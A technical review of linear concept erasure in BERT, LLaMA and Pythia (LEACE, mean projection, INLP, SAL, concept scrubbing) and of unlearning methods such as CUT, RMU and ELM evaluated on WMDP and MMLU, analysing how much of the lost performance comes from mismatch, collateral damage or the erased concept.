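In *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) repeated the test with all three methods. They erased coarse part of speech (12 classes, such as noun and verb), fine-grained part of speech (45 classes) and dependency labels (41 grammatical roles, such as subject and object). Before erasure, BERT predicted 94.12% of words correctly. The KL columns in the table give the Kullback–Leibler divergence between BERT's word probabilities before and after erasure. All figures come from a single run.

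| Concept | Method | Accuracy after erasure (%) | After random deletion (%) | KL after erasure | KL after random deletion | Accuracy with labels restored (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse part of speech | LEACE | 90.18 | 93.95 | 0.19 | 0.00 | 96.79 |
| | Mean projection | 86.87 | 94.05 | 0.49 | 0.00 | 96.80 |
| | INLP | 72.95 | 90.21 | 1.99 | 0.47 | 96.56 |
| Fine-grained part of speech | LEACE | 70.96 | 94.01 | 1.06 | 0.02 | 96.83 |
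| | Mean projection | 65.39 | 93.85 | 1.63 | 0.02 | 96.81 |
| | INLP | 14.60 | 4.86 | 6.08 | 8.90 | 92.23 |
| Dependency labels | LEACE | 86.82 | 93.71 | 0.34 | 0.02 | 96.58 |
| | Mean projection | 79.49 | 93.98 | 0.89 | 0.28 | 96.75 |
| | INLP | 8.74 | 4.67 | 7.97 | 8.98 | 87.06 |

In this experiment, accuracy measures how often BERT outputs the correct word when that word is visible in its input, a task close to copying. Ordinary language-modelling scores for BERT measure how well it predicts masked words, as it is trained to do. The intact model gets 56.98% of masked words right.

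The near-copying also shows how little LEACE had erased. After LEACE, a linear classifier could identify the coarse part of speech for only 25.87% of words, less than the 31.76% it would get by always predicting the most common class. Yet BERT still predicted 90.18% of the words themselves correctly, and knowing a word is usually enough to tell its part of speech. Most of the information must therefore have survived in a form that the linear classifier could not detect. If erasure had been complete, BERT's predictions would have been independent of part of speech and would have matched it at most 31.76% of the time. Word accuracy could have been only slightly higher, because some words, such as "record", have more than one part of speech. The 3.94-point drop in BERT's accuracy is the effect of linear guardedness, and full erasure would have lowered accuracy far more.

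### Separating the three costs

The difference between LEACE and mean projection is almost entirely mismatch. Both methods delete the same directions and differ only in where they map the rest of the vector, so either output can be computed from the other. Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025) prove in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* that a linear classifier retrained on either method's output, without a penalty on large weights, makes the same predictions.

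BERT's original output layer nevertheless does better after LEACE than after mean projection, by 3.31 points for coarse part of speech, 5.57 for fine-grained part of speech and 7.33 for dependency labels, which is half of the 14.63 points lost with mean projection on dependency labels. The two methods may not have deleted exactly the same directions in practice, since their reported changes in rank (the number of independent dimensions in the data) differ. But once the experimenters had restored the labels and retrained the output layer, the two methods came within 0.2 points of each other on every property, as expected from the theorem.

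Holstege and colleagues use the same freedom in their eraser, SPLICE. It deletes the same directions as LEACE but also preserves the covariance between the representation and the labels of a chosen task. They expect this to help most when nobody retrains the output layer, as is usual with language models.

Restoring the labels gives a rough measure of how much other useful information erasure removes. The labels bring back the concept and retraining removes the mismatch, so any remaining loss of accuracy comes from that other information. The appropriate baseline is an intact model that also receives the labels and a retrained output layer. Elazar and colleagues found this model to be 3 to 4 points more accurate than the original, which puts the baseline at 97% to 98%. Accuracy with LEACE and mean projection is within about 1.5 points of this baseline for every property. With INLP, it is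 about 10 points below the baseline for dependency labels and 5 points below for fine-grained part of speech.

INLP's collateral cost accounts for only a small part of the damage. Erasing fine-grained part of speech with INLP cut accuracy from 94.12% to 14.60%, and retraining the output layer with the labels supplied brought it back to 92.23%. A label with 45 possible values cannot by itself identify a word among tens of thousands, so the erased vectors must still have contained most of what distinguishes one noun from another, though the original output layer could no longer use it. The loss was mainly concept cost and mismatch cost. This control cannot separate the two because it changes both at once. Separating them would require another run that retrains the output layer without supplying the labels.

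### When the random control is harsher than the eraser

For fine-grained part of speech and dependency labels, deleting random directions hurt BERT more than INLP did. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues correctly conclude that INLP gives no evidence that BERT used these properties, but the random control was not a fair match. INLP made 779 deletions for dependency labels, but many of them overlapped, so the rank of the data fell by only 629, from 739 to 110. Random directions hardly ever overlap completely, so 779 of them fill all 768 dimensions, and the control had probably deleted everything. Its accuracy of 4.67% may be what BERT scores by giving the same answer for every word. Elazar and colleagues also got 4.67% with masked words when they deleted 820 random directions.

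The original experiment led to a different conclusion about fine-grained part of speech. INLP made 585 deletions and accuracy fell to 12.31%, while the random control stayed at 56.47%. In the replication, INLP made 765 deletions and the control fell to 4.86%. Whether a property passes the test can therefore depend on how many rounds INLP runs.

LEACE and mean projection delete so few directions that the number of dimensions lost explains very little of the damage they do. For coarse part of speech, deleting 12 random directions does at most 0.17 points of damage, compared with 3.94 for LEACE and 7.25 for mean projection. INLP deletes 240 directions. Deleting 240 random ones instead does 3.91 points of damage, compared with 21.17 for INLP, so the number of dimensions lost explains less than a fifth of INLP's damage.

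### When the words are masked

With the words masked, BERT has to infer them from context, which is closer to what a language model normally does. Each cell in the table lists the word accuracy after erasure, then the accuracy with the labels restored, both in percent. The intact model scored 56.98%.

| Method | Coarse part of speech | Fine-grained part of speech | Dependency labels |
|---|---|---|---|
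| LEACE | 50.44 → 64.78 | 37.60 → 66.80 | 48.20 → 64.41 |
| Mean projection | 48.56 → 65.09 | 34.20 → 66.95 | 44.61 → 64.72 |
| INLP | 33.29 → 64.63 | 13.94 → 63.97 | 16.96 → 61.95 |

Restoring the labels raises accuracy well above that of the intact model. The labels describe the masked word, so they give BERT information that it could not have gotten from the context. Recovery to 56.98% would therefore not have shown that the eraser had removed nothing else.

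INLP leaves BERT 17 to 31 points less accurate than LEACE does, but the difference shrinks to at most 3 points after retraining with the labels. Little of INLP's extra damage is therefore collateral. Either the output layer could not use the altered vectors, or INLP had removed part-of-speech information that LEACE left behind.

The KL divergence gives a rough estimate of the rise in perplexity, because it would equal the rise in loss if the intact model's probabilities were the true ones. LEACE's divergence was 0.50 for coarse part of speech, 0.74 for dependency labels and 1.37 for fine-grained part of speech. If these figures are in nats, they would multiply perplexity by 1.65, 2.1 and 3.9 respectively. The true factors could be higher or lower, because the intact model is often wrong.

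The average also hides large differences between kinds of words. When Elazar and colleagues erased coarse part of speech with INLP, accuracy on masked conjunctions fell from 78.01% to 4.28% and on determiners such as "the" from 82.29% to 16.64%, while accuracy on nouns fell only from 42.91% to 34.26%. In the sentences they inspected, BERT replaced "and" with "rotate" and "of" with "say". Part of speech is more informative for conjunctions and determiners because there are few of them to choose from, whereas there are thousands of nouns. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues found a similar pattern with the gentler methods, which lowered accuracy by 67.65 points on determiners but did not lower it on verbs.

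### Erasing from earlier layers

The experiments so far changed only the last layer, so the change could affect only the output layer. *LEACE* repeated amnesic probing on each of BERT's layers in turn, again with visible words. Each time, it erased coarse part of speech, now with 18 classes, from one layer and let the later layers run as usual. LEACE reduced the rank of the representation by 17, one less than the number of classes. INLP reduced it by 360 over 20 rounds, after which a linear classifier could still predict part of speech better than by guessing the most common class.

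LEACE changed accuracy and loss only mildly up to layer 8 and reduced accuracy most at layer 11. With INLP, the effect peaked at layer 6, but INLP had deleted almost half of the dimensions, so this peak might only show where BERT is most sensitive to losing many dimensions at once. LEACE's result is easier to attribute to part of speech, and it agrees with Elazar and colleagues, who compared INLP with random deletion and also found the largest effect at layer 11.

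Later layers can rebuild a concept erased at an early layer, so a small effect from erasing it there does not show that the concept is unimportant at that layer. Elazar and colleagues erased coarse part of speech from one of the first seven layers and then trained new classifiers on the layers after it. These classifiers were 6 to 13 points less accurate than usual, compared with 17 to 46 points after erasure from a later layer. The early layers' vectors must still have contained enough information for later layers to reconstruct the part of speech, which partly explains the small measured effect. Erasing the concept at every layer makes this reconstruction harder.

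Even a precise eraser may give a poor estimate of how much a model relies on a concept. *LIBERTy* (Toker, Calderon and colleagues, 2026) generated pairs of medical posts that differed only in one symptom and its consequences, which showed how much the symptom changed a model's diagnosis. It then tried to predict these changes by erasing the symptom with LEACE. The average error was 0.65, where 0 is perfect, and LEACE ordered only 46% of pairs of effects correctly. The best method, which looked for a similar post with the other value of the symptom, had an error of 0.36 and ordered 75% of pairs correctly. LEACE ran only on the open models, so the two averages cover slightly different sets of models. Mismatch and surviving traces of the symptom could both have contributed to LEACE's errors.

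### Gender and profession in biographies

Researchers who erase a concept to make a model fairer measure lost performance differently. A standard test uses about 393,000 short biographies from the web, each labelled with the person's gender and one of 28 professions. BERT turns each biography into one vector, and a linear classifier predicts the profession. For each profession, bias is the difference between the shares of women and men whose profession the classifier predicts correctly. Researchers combine the 28 differences by taking their root mean square.

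*LEACE* erased gender from the vectors with a single deletion. Profession accuracy fell from 79.3% to 77.3%, and the gender gap fell from 0.198 to 0.084. These figures appear to be for the classifier trained on the original vectors, because the paper reports a refitted classifier separately. Refitting the classifier on the erased vectors raised accuracy to 78.1%, but it also raised the gap to 0.158.

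Refitting recovered 0.8 of the 2.0 points of accuracy lost, so the mismatch cost is 0.8 points. The remaining 1.2 points are concept and collateral cost combined, as far as these can be measured with a linear classifier. Some concept cost is expected because gender is correlated with profession and therefore helps predict it.

The gap can return even though a linear classifier cannot predict gender from the erased vectors, because LEACE equalises the averages for women and men over the whole dataset, while the gap compares women and men within a profession. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that these two kinds of equality conflict when the task and the concept are correlated.

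Suppose the only professions are nurse and surgeon, and that 80% of the women and 20% of the men are nurses. A classifier gives each biography a score for "nurse". If nurses averaged 1 and surgeons 0, whatever their gender, women would average 0.8 and men 0.2, so the score would correlate with gender. LEACE makes the overall averages for women and men equal. If the score still separates nurses from surgeons, women must score lower than men within at least one of the professions. A classifier that uses all the remaining information about profession also picks up these differences, which may be why refitting widened the gap.

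As a remedy, He and colleagues propose equalising the averages within each class of the task. In tests on images, including chest X-rays, this recovered most of the task performance lost with LEACE and left little more of the concept within each class than LEACE did.

Ravfogel and colleagues had already done something similar with INLP on the biographies, training each gender classifier on people from a single, randomly chosen profession. Even with a refitted profession classifier, the gap fell from 0.184 to 0.095, well below the 0.158 that LEACE left after refitting. Accuracy fell 5.7 points, from 80.9% to 75.2%, compared with 1.2 points for LEACE. Part of that loss may come from removing gender within professions, but INLP also used 300 classifiers, so much of it could be a side effect of deleting so many directions.

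## Erasing part of speech from every layer

When researchers erased part of speech from one of BERT's early layers, the later layers partly rebuilt it, so a concept erased at one layer can still influence the model's predictions. To prevent this, *LEACE* introduced concept scrubbing, which erases the concept at every layer. The paper used it to measure how much the next-token loss of seven language models rises when part of speech cannot be linearly decoded from any layer.

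### Fitting the erasers in order

Concept scrubbing works through the model from the first layer to the last:

1. Collect the vectors that enter the first layer for a large sample of text.
2. Fit a LEACE eraser to these vectors and their part-of-speech labels, and apply it.
3. Run the first layer on the erased vectors and collect its output.
4. Fit a new eraser to that output, and continue in the same way to the last layer.

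Each eraser changes the vectors at every later layer. Fitting all the erasers on the intact model and then switching them on together would be simpler, but the later erasers might delete the wrong directions because they were fitted to the old vectors.

For example, let C and W each be +1 or −1, independently and with equal probability, and suppose a layer receives the vector (C, W, CW). Only the first coordinate's average depends on C, so LEACE sets that coordinate to zero. The other two coordinates still determine C, because their product is C. Now suppose the layer outputs two numbers. The first output is a copy of the first coordinate. The second is a backup, which equals the product of the other two coordinates if the first coordinate is zero, and is zero otherwise.

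The backup is always zero in the intact model, so an eraser fitted there deletes only the copy. Once the earlier eraser is on, the copy is zero and the backup equals C, so a linear classifier can read the concept perfectly from the backup. An eraser fitted to the altered vectors would delete the backup. The example is contrived, but BERT rebuilds part of speech after it is erased, which shows that real networks can recover a concept in a similar way. *On the Encoding of Gender in Transformer-based ASR Representations* (2024) fits its erasers in the same order, for the same reason, to remove the speaker's gender from speech-recognition models.

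INLP deletes too many directions to be used for scrubbing. According to *LEACE*, applying it at several layers makes a model produce gibberish. The main practical drawback of scrubbing is storage, since keeping every token's vector between steps took up to 500 gigabytes. Recomputing the vectors from the start for each layer avoids this, but the computation then grows with the square of the number of layers.

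### The experiment

The experiment used three of Meta's LLaMA models, with 7, 13 and 30 billion parameters, and four of EleutherAI's Pythia models, with 160 million to 12 billion. For each model, the experimenters fitted the erasers on 2²² tokens (about 4.2 million) and measured the loss on another 2²². The text for Pythia came from the validation set of the Pile, the dataset Pythia was trained on, and the text for LLaMA came from RedPajama, a replication of LLaMA's training data.

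Neither collection has part-of-speech labels, so the spaCy library assigned them automatically. Its mistakes may not weaken the erasure. If spaCy sometimes confuses nouns with adjectives, but its mistakes depend only on the true tag, the average representations for the two labels move closer together along the same directions, and LEACE deletes the same subspace. Mistakes that depend on the word or its context could change that subspace.

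The control again deletes a random subspace with the same number of dimensions, chosen anew for each batch of text. *LEACE* also scrubbed each model with spectral attribute removal (SAL), an earlier linear eraser that uses an orthogonal projection to delete the directions in which the class averages differ. For a yes-or-no concept, SAL is equivalent to mean projection. *LEACE* used the full-rank version of SAL, which deletes all of these directions and therefore also guarantees linear guardedness.

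The erasers act on the input to each block (the repeated unit that makes up a layer), just after the model normalises it. In LLaMA and Pythia, a block receives a normalised copy of the vector and adds its output to the original, which bypasses the block. The erasure therefore appears to change what the blocks receive but not the original vector. If so, some information about part of speech can still reach the output layer through that vector.

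### What scrubbing did to the loss

All figures in the table are in bits per byte. The last column gives the unigram entropy, which is the loss of a predictor that uses token frequencies but not context.

| Model | Intact | Random deletion | LEACE | SAL | Unigram entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 3.24 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 13B | 0.66 | 0.66 | 1.84 | 3.26 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 3.16 | 2.90 |
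| Pythia 160M | 0.90 | 0.99 | 2.79 | 3.53 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.70 | 0.72 | 2.25 | 3.44 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.64 | 0.66 | 3.57 | 4.17 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 | 4.69 | 2.66 |

At four bytes per token, even the smallest increase with LEACE, 1.04 bits per byte for LLaMA 7B, multiplies perplexity by about 18. The increase of 2.93 for Pythia 6.9B multiplies it by about 3,400. Random deletion raises the loss by 0.09 bits per byte in the smallest model and by 0.02 or less in the others.

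*LEACE* concludes that language models rely heavily on linearly encoded part-of-speech information. The results show that these models, with their weights unchanged, depend on something in the deleted directions. But the random control matches only the number of deleted dimensions, not their variance. In a model with 4,096 numbers per vector, 16 random directions contain on average 0.4% of the variance. The directions that separate nouns from verbs and punctuation probably contain much more, and deleting that much variance might damage the model regardless of what it encodes.

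A better control would delete random directions that remove as much of the vector as the eraser does. *Decomposing the Depth Profile of Fine-Tuning* (2026) uses an "energy-matched" control of this kind in an experiment that erases negation, sentiment and entailment from individual layers of BERT with LEACE. It measures how much the distance between pairs of minimally different sentences shrinks. At layer 11, erasing negation shrank this distance by 9.9%, compared with 0.1% for the random control. This supports the idea that the direction itself matters, but the experiment did not measure next-token loss or scrub all layers together.

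The differences between models are another reason not to treat the increases in loss as a measure of how much part of speech helps predict the next word. LLaMA 7B and Pythia 6.9B both have 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per vector, and their losses before scrubbing are similar, yet scrubbing raises Pythia's loss almost three times as much. How much part of speech helps prediction depends mainly on the language. The two text collections and tokenizers differ, but hardly enough to explain the gap. More likely, the two networks differ in how sensitive they are to altered vectors.

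### How much of the rise must be mismatch

The unigram entropy gives a lower bound on the mismatch cost, the part of the increase that retraining could remove. The bound is this reference's own calculation from the published figures. However badly an eraser damages the vectors, a retrained network could ignore them and give each token its overall frequency. Its loss would then equal the unigram entropy U. If L′ is the measured loss after scrubbing, the mismatch cost M therefore satisfies

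$$M \ge L' - U$$

After LEACE, Pythia 6.9B has a loss of 3.57, which is worse than the 2.66 that a table of token frequencies would get. Its loss rose by 2.93, and mismatch must account for at least 3.57 − 2.66 = 0.91 of that rise, because removing information cannot push the best achievable loss above 2.66. The next table gives this lower bound for every model, along with its share of the total increase.

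| Model | Minimum mismatch with LEACE | Minimum mismatch with SAL |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | no bound | 0.34 (13%) |
| LLaMA 13B | no bound | 0.36 (14%) |
| LLaMA 30B | no bound | 0.26 (10%) |
| Pythia 160M | 0.13 (7%) | 0.87 (33%) |
| Pythia 1.4B | no bound | 0.78 (28%) |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.91 (31%) | 1.51 (43%) |
| Pythia 12B | 0.54 (21%) | 2.03 (50%) |

"No bound" means that the scrubbed model still does better than the frequency table, so the calculation is consistent with any split between lost information and mismatch. With LEACE, LLaMA 7B keeps 53% of the advantage that context gave it over the frequency table, and LLaMA 30B keeps 41%. The published figures don't show how much of the lost advantage retraining would recover.

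The true mismatch is probably well above these minimums, because a retrained network could use more information than token frequencies. BERT could still identify 90% of its input words after LEACE had erased part of speech from its last layer. A network that can identify only the current word can still use word-pair frequencies, which predict the next word much better than single-word frequencies do. The current word should be easy to identify if the original vectors bypass the erasers, as they appear to.

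### Why SAL costs more than LEACE

In every model, SAL raises the loss by 0.60 to 1.51 bits per byte more than LEACE does. *LEACE* interprets this as more damage to other useful features, and notes that an experiment with SAL alone would have overestimated the effect of part of speech. At a single layer, however, SAL and mean projection both remove the same information as LEACE, so SAL's extra damage there comes from mismatch.

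This happens for two reasons. SAL, like mean projection, fills in none of what it deletes, whereas LEACE fills in part. SAL also has no bias term to restore the average vector, so it shifts every vector by the same amount, and the later layers receive inputs with the wrong average.

Holstege and colleagues measured the difference at the last layer of BERT, using the biographies with gender erased. The intact model predicted 81.31% of professions correctly. Without retraining, accuracy was 81.07% after LEACE and 78.35% after SAL. With the last layer retrained, accuracy was 81.62% after LEACE and 81.47% after SAL, a difference within the margin of error, so nearly all of SAL's extra damage came from a mismatch that retraining corrected.

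This equivalence does not strictly extend to scrubbing. The first layer's fixed weights process different inputs under the two methods, so from the second layer on, the erasers start from different vectors and may delete different information. If the equivalence held approximately for the whole network, SAL's mismatch in LLaMA 7B would be at least the 1.51 bits per byte between SAL and LEACE, or 59% of SAL's total increase. The unigram bound alone gives 13%. The argument in *LEACE* about overestimation also applies to LEACE. It moves the vectors less than SAL does, but results from a later method with less mismatch could show that LEACE also overestimated the effect.

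### Why the entropy of one tag is not a ceiling

The standard set of universal part-of-speech tags has 17 members, so one tag contains at most log₂ 17, or 4.09 bits. At four bytes per token, that is 1.02 bits per byte, which is less than every increase with LEACE. If 1.02 were an upper limit on the increase caused by losing part of speech, the rest, such as 1.91 bits per byte for Pythia 6.9B, would have to be a side effect.

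This reasoning would be sound if scrubbing erased only one tag, but it erases the tags of all the words in the context. Suppose three earlier words are each a noun or a verb, independently and with equal probability, and each of the eight combinations leads to a different next word. A predictor that has the tags is always right. If an eraser removes all three tags and nothing else reveals them, the loss on the next word rises by 3 bits, although each tag contains only 1 bit. The same tags may also help predict many later words, in which case erasing them raises the loss on each of those words too.

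The valid ceiling is the joint entropy of all the erased tags. Even if each tag added only 2 bits given the tags before it, the ceiling for a 500-word context would be 1,000 bits per predicted token, which is too high to rule anything out. There is no useful floor either, because linear guardedness does not provide one.

### Narrower concepts

Part of speech is an unusually broad concept, because every word has one and nearly every prediction depends on it. *LEACE* calls for experiments on much narrower concepts, including tests of whether behavior changes as expected. Later work has tried some narrower concepts, mostly without measuring next-token loss.

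The closest match is *Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization* by Kumon and Yanaka (2025), who trained small models with three encoder and three decoder layers to translate artificial English sentences into Japanese or into logical formulas. In the training sentences, prepositional phrases modified only direct objects, as in "gave the pen on the table to Liam". One test used phrases that modify an indirect object, as in "gave the girl in the room a hat". The full models handled these correctly about half the time, but a subnetwork found by pruning scored over 91% on both tasks.

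Kumon and Yanaka then scrubbed different amounts of grammatical information from every layer. Removing all information about where phrases begin and end cut the subnetwork's accuracy to almost zero. Removing it only for modified indirect objects lowered accuracy much less, even though all the test sentences had that structure. They conclude that the subnetwork partly relied on a shortcut that did not use the grammar.

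In one case, erasure helped the frozen network. In a harder test, where the phrase modified the subject, removing information about phrases that modify direct objects raised accuracy considerably, especially for logical formulas. Kumon and Yanaka suggest that the subnetwork had overfitted to direct objects.

To check for side effects, they trained a new linear classifier on the scrubbed encoder's output to translate individual content words, a task that needs no grammar. Because the classifier was trained on the scrubbed output, a mismatch between the two does not lower its score. Before scrubbing, this kind of classifier translated every content word correctly in 88% to 90% of sentences. Removing phrase information lowered this by 1 to 7 points, and removing grammatical roles left it almost unchanged. The encoder's output therefore kept most of the information about individual words, even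 though the erasure had made the subnetwork useless for its main task.

Their check that the part-of-speech information was gone is less convincing. A linear classifier labeled every word correctly in almost none of the test sentences, and from this they infer that nonlinear traces are negligible. But a linear classifier cannot detect such traces, and a classifier that gets most labels right may still mislabel at least one word in nearly every sentence.

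Holstege and colleagues tried to erase an even narrower concept from Llama 2 7B, the stereotype that links professions such as plumber with men, while keeping factual gender, as in "waitress". For prompts such as "The plumber wanted that", they estimated how much each kind of information changes the odds of "he" over "she" as the next word. A factor of 1 means no effect. Erasing the stereotype from the last nine layers in order reduced its factor from 3.59 to 0.90 with LEACE and 1.18 with SAL. The factor for factual gender should have stayed at 15.71, but it rose to 26.12 with LEACE and fell to 6.48 with SAL. The average loss over ordinary text might barely reflect these large side effects, because few next words are "he" or "she".

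Yadav, Ortu and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?*, used LEACE to erase politics from the representations of prompts and test whether models refuse some requests because the requests are political. They fitted the eraser on 150 political prompts and 150 prompts about other taboo subjects. This is a very small sample for vectors with thousands of numbers, so although LEACE makes the two groups' averages equal on the fitting sample, they may still differ on new prompts. The experiment measured the refusal rate, so it doesn't show how much the erasure raises the loss.

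### Less mismatch, or retraining

One way to separate the costs is to develop erasers that cause less mismatch. In *MANCE*, Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar (2026) hypothesize that the vectors produced by natural text lie near a curved surface with far fewer dimensions than the whole space. An edit that moves a vector along this surface should damage other concepts less than one that moves it off the surface. Their method trains a nonlinear classifier for the concept and finds the direction that most changes its prediction. It then keeps only the part of that direction along which nearby natural vectors vary, and moves the vector a short distance along it. After several rounds, it trains a new classifier to find what remains of the concept.

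Avitan and colleagues tested this on three concepts, using representations from 13 language models. Adding their method to earlier erasers left less of the concept for nonlinear classifiers to detect, with little harm to other concepts. They scored the results with classifiers and did not measure next-token loss. However, the edited vectors keep their original length, so they could be put back into the model. Avitan and colleagues point out that Obliviator, the task-aware eraser described earlier, does not guarantee this.

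The more direct way is to retrain the network with the erasers in place. *LEACE* proposes scrubbing during pretraining or fine-tuning, but its experiment scrubbed models that were already trained, as did Kumon and Yanaka's. Someone could scrub Pythia 6.9B, train its weights on ordinary text with the erasers on, and refit the erasers regularly as the vectors change. If the loss fell from 3.57 to 1.5, for example, that would suggest that 2.07 of the 2.93 bits per byte came from mismatch.

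Such a fall in loss could also happen because the network had recovered part of speech. *LEACE* warns that training might get around the erasers by encoding the concept in a completely nonlinear way, in which case the experiment would underestimate the concept cost. To tell the two causes apart, the experimenters would need to train strong nonlinear classifiers on the vectors before and after retraining, and check whether part of speech had become easier to recover.

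## Unlearning hazardous knowledge in a trained model

To make a model unlearn a body of knowledge such as virology, researchers usually fine-tune its weights, because such knowledge has no labels for an eraser like LEACE to use. It is a large collection of facts, and the model may use different ones in every sentence.

How much performance a model loses to unlearning depends heavily on the method and its settings. For Zephyr-7B, a commonly used model, the reported loss on MMLU ranges from 0.9 to 17.0 points.

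### Scrambling the activations: CUT and RMU

Li and colleagues developed the best-known method alongside the WMDP questions. They first called it Contrastive Unlearn Tuning (CUT), then changed its objective and renamed it Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU) in the later version of their paper.

CUT works on the activations of a single layer. Let $h(x)$ be the original model's activations for a text $x$ at that layer, and $h'(x)$ those of the model in training. For forget text $x_f$ and retain text $x_r$, CUT minimises

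$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert h'(x_f) - (h(x_f) + c\,v)\rVert^2 + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h'(x_r) - h(x_r)\rVert^2$$

The vector $v$ is meant to point from expertise to ignorance. To find it, Li and colleagues gave the original model two short prompts, one describing it as a novice in a topic and the other as an expert, and subtracted the expert activations from the novice ones. The first term of the loss pushes the activations on forget text far in this direction ($c$ was 50), while the second keeps the activations on retain text where they were. Training changes only the chosen layer and the two before it, and alternates between biology and cybersecurity text.

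RMU drops the novice direction and instead pushes the activations on forget text towards a random direction $u$, as described in *Neuralyzing the Trace* (Zehavi, Jourdan and Aïvodji, 2026). The first term becomes $\lVert h'(x_f) - c\,u\rVert^2$, and the retain term stays the same.

Neither version specifies what the model should predict instead. Both deliberately create a mismatch on forget text, while the retain term is meant to keep the mismatch at zero everywhere else. A lower score after this treatment does not prove that the model has lost the knowledge.

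### What CUT cost in 2024

Li and colleagues tested CUT on two open chat models from 2023, Zephyr-7B and Yi-34B. MT-Bench, in the last row, is a conversation test that GPT-4 scored from 1 to 10. All other figures are percentages of correct answers.

| Test | Zephyr-7B | Zephyr-7B with CUT | Yi-34B | Yi-34B with CUT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology | 65.5 | 29.3 | 76.3 | 30.9 |
| WMDP cybersecurity | 42.9 | 24.9 | 45.8 | 29.2 |
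| WMDP chemistry (not targeted) | 44.2 | 40.5 | 54.4 | 50.2 |
| MMLU, all subjects | 58.5 | 57.0 | 72.9 | 69.0 |
| MMLU virology | 52.4 | 22.9 | 56.6 | 27.7 |
| MMLU computer security | 63.0 | 50.0 | 84.0 | 46.0 |
| MMLU college biology | 65.3 | 64.6 | 88.2 | 81.9 |
| MMLU college computer science | 50.0 | 47.0 | 67.0 | 52.0 |
| MT-Bench | 7.33 | 7.20 | 7.65 | 7.11 |

Zephyr-7B and Yi-34B both lost almost 90% of their above-chance score on WMDP biology. Their average MMLU scores fell by 1.5 and 3.9 points respectively, but the losses were much larger in the subjects closest to the targeted knowledge. Virology scores fell to about chance in both models, and computer security scores fell by 13 points in Zephyr-7B and 38 in Yi-34B.

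The nearby subjects, virology and computer security, hardly affect the average because they have so few questions. MMLU has roughly 14,000 questions, according to *ICCU* (2026), of which 166 are on virology and 100 on computer security. Zephyr-7B lost 62 correct answers in these two subjects, which lowers its overall score by 0.44 points. The other 55 subjects account for about 1.1 points of its loss. For Yi-34B, the same two subjects account for only 0.6 of the 3.9 points lost, so most of its loss also comes from other subjects.

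Subjects with few questions also give noisy scores. With 100 questions, the standard error is about 5 points, so Zephyr-7B's 3-point drop in college computer science could easily be chance. Yi-34B's 15-point drop is harder to explain by chance.

Li and colleagues did not try to unlearn chemistry because they were unsure whether the benefit would outweigh the loss of general ability. Chemistry scores still fell by about 4 points, though part of this drop could be noise because that version of the test had only 412 questions.

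They also checked whether the effect extended beyond the published questions, using 122 biology questions they had withheld from WMDP as too sensitive to release. Both models scored about the same on these as on the public set, before and after unlearning, so the drop in the public score is not limited to less sensitive questions.

Three older methods did far worse on Zephyr-7B. LLMU lowered WMDP biology accuracy by 6.0 points and MMLU by 13.3. SSD, which shrinks the weights that matter most for forget text, lowered them by 10.3 and 17.0. SCRUB trains the model to diverge from its original predictions on forget text and match them on retain text. The paper reports two sets of scores for it, probably from different settings. In one, SCRUB scored 45.2% on WMDP biology, 53.7% on MMLU and 7.09 on MT-Bench. In the other, it scored 43.4%, 51.9% and 1.43, which means the model could no longer hold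 a conversation, though its MMLU score barely reflected this.

### Forgetting a school subject

Li and colleagues also tested how precisely CUT removes a subject by using it to unlearn harmless MMLU subjects, with textbooks as the forget text. Unlearning physics reduced physics accuracy from 38.8% to 22.2%, while accuracy in the mathematics subjects fell only from 34.6% to 33.5%. Law was much harder to isolate. Accuracy in international and professional law fell from 56.7% to 22.9%, but jurisprudence, which the model was supposed to keep, also fell from 71.3% to 32.4%. Unlearning economics reduced econometrics accuracy from 45.6% to 36.8%.

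Unlearning physics lowered the full MMLU score by 2.0 points, unlearning law by 7.8 and unlearning economics by 2.5. Part of this loss is intended, because the full test includes the forgotten subjects. Professional law alone makes up about 11% of the questions.

*Hallucination-Guided Unlearning* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) reports better results on the same three tasks. The method samples a model's answers, finds claims that a trusted source does not support, traces them to individual neurons and turns those neurons down. After the method removed physics from Zephyr-7B, the model scored 14.6% on physics and 58.9% on all of MMLU, up from 58.6% before.

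Both figures are hard to reconcile with successful forgetting. A model that knew no physics would score about 25% by guessing, and 14.6% is too far below that to be bad luck. The model must either still have information about which answers are right or have some other bias in which letters it chooses. Physics makes up about 3.5% of MMLU, so a 24-point fall there should lower the overall score by about 0.8 points, but the overall score rose by 0.3.

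### Training the model to predict like a novice

Erasure of Language Memory (ELM), which Gandikota, Feucht and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Erasing Conceptual Knowledge from Language Models*, gives the model a definite target on forget text. The original model predicts each next token three times: normally, after a prefix that attributes the text to an expert in the subject, and after one that attributes it to a novice. ELM combines the three predictions:

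$$p^{*}(x_t) \;\propto\; p(x_t)\left(\frac{p(x_t \mid \text{novice})}{p(x_t \mid \text{expert})}\right)^{\eta}$$

All the probabilities also depend on the earlier tokens, and $\eta$ sets the strength of the change.

Suppose only two next tokens are possible, a technical term and an everyday word. The original model gives them probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. With the novice prefix it gives 0.4 and 0.6, and with the expert prefix 0.8 and 0.2. The novice-to-expert ratios are 0.5 for the technical term and 3 for the everyday word. If $\eta$ is 1, multiplying these ratios by the original probabilities gives 0.3 and 1.2, which become 0.2 and 0.8 after rescaling. The technical term's probability drops from 0.6 to 0.2, and with $\eta$ at 2 it would drop to 0.04. Words that experts and novices use equally often keep their relative probabilities.

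Training then minimises the cross-entropy between the edited model's predictions and this target on forget text, and between its predictions and the original model's on retain text. A third, optional term trains the model on passages generated from the target distribution, so that it still writes coherently about the erased subject. ELM trains only low-rank adapters, small matrices added to the existing weights in the early layers.

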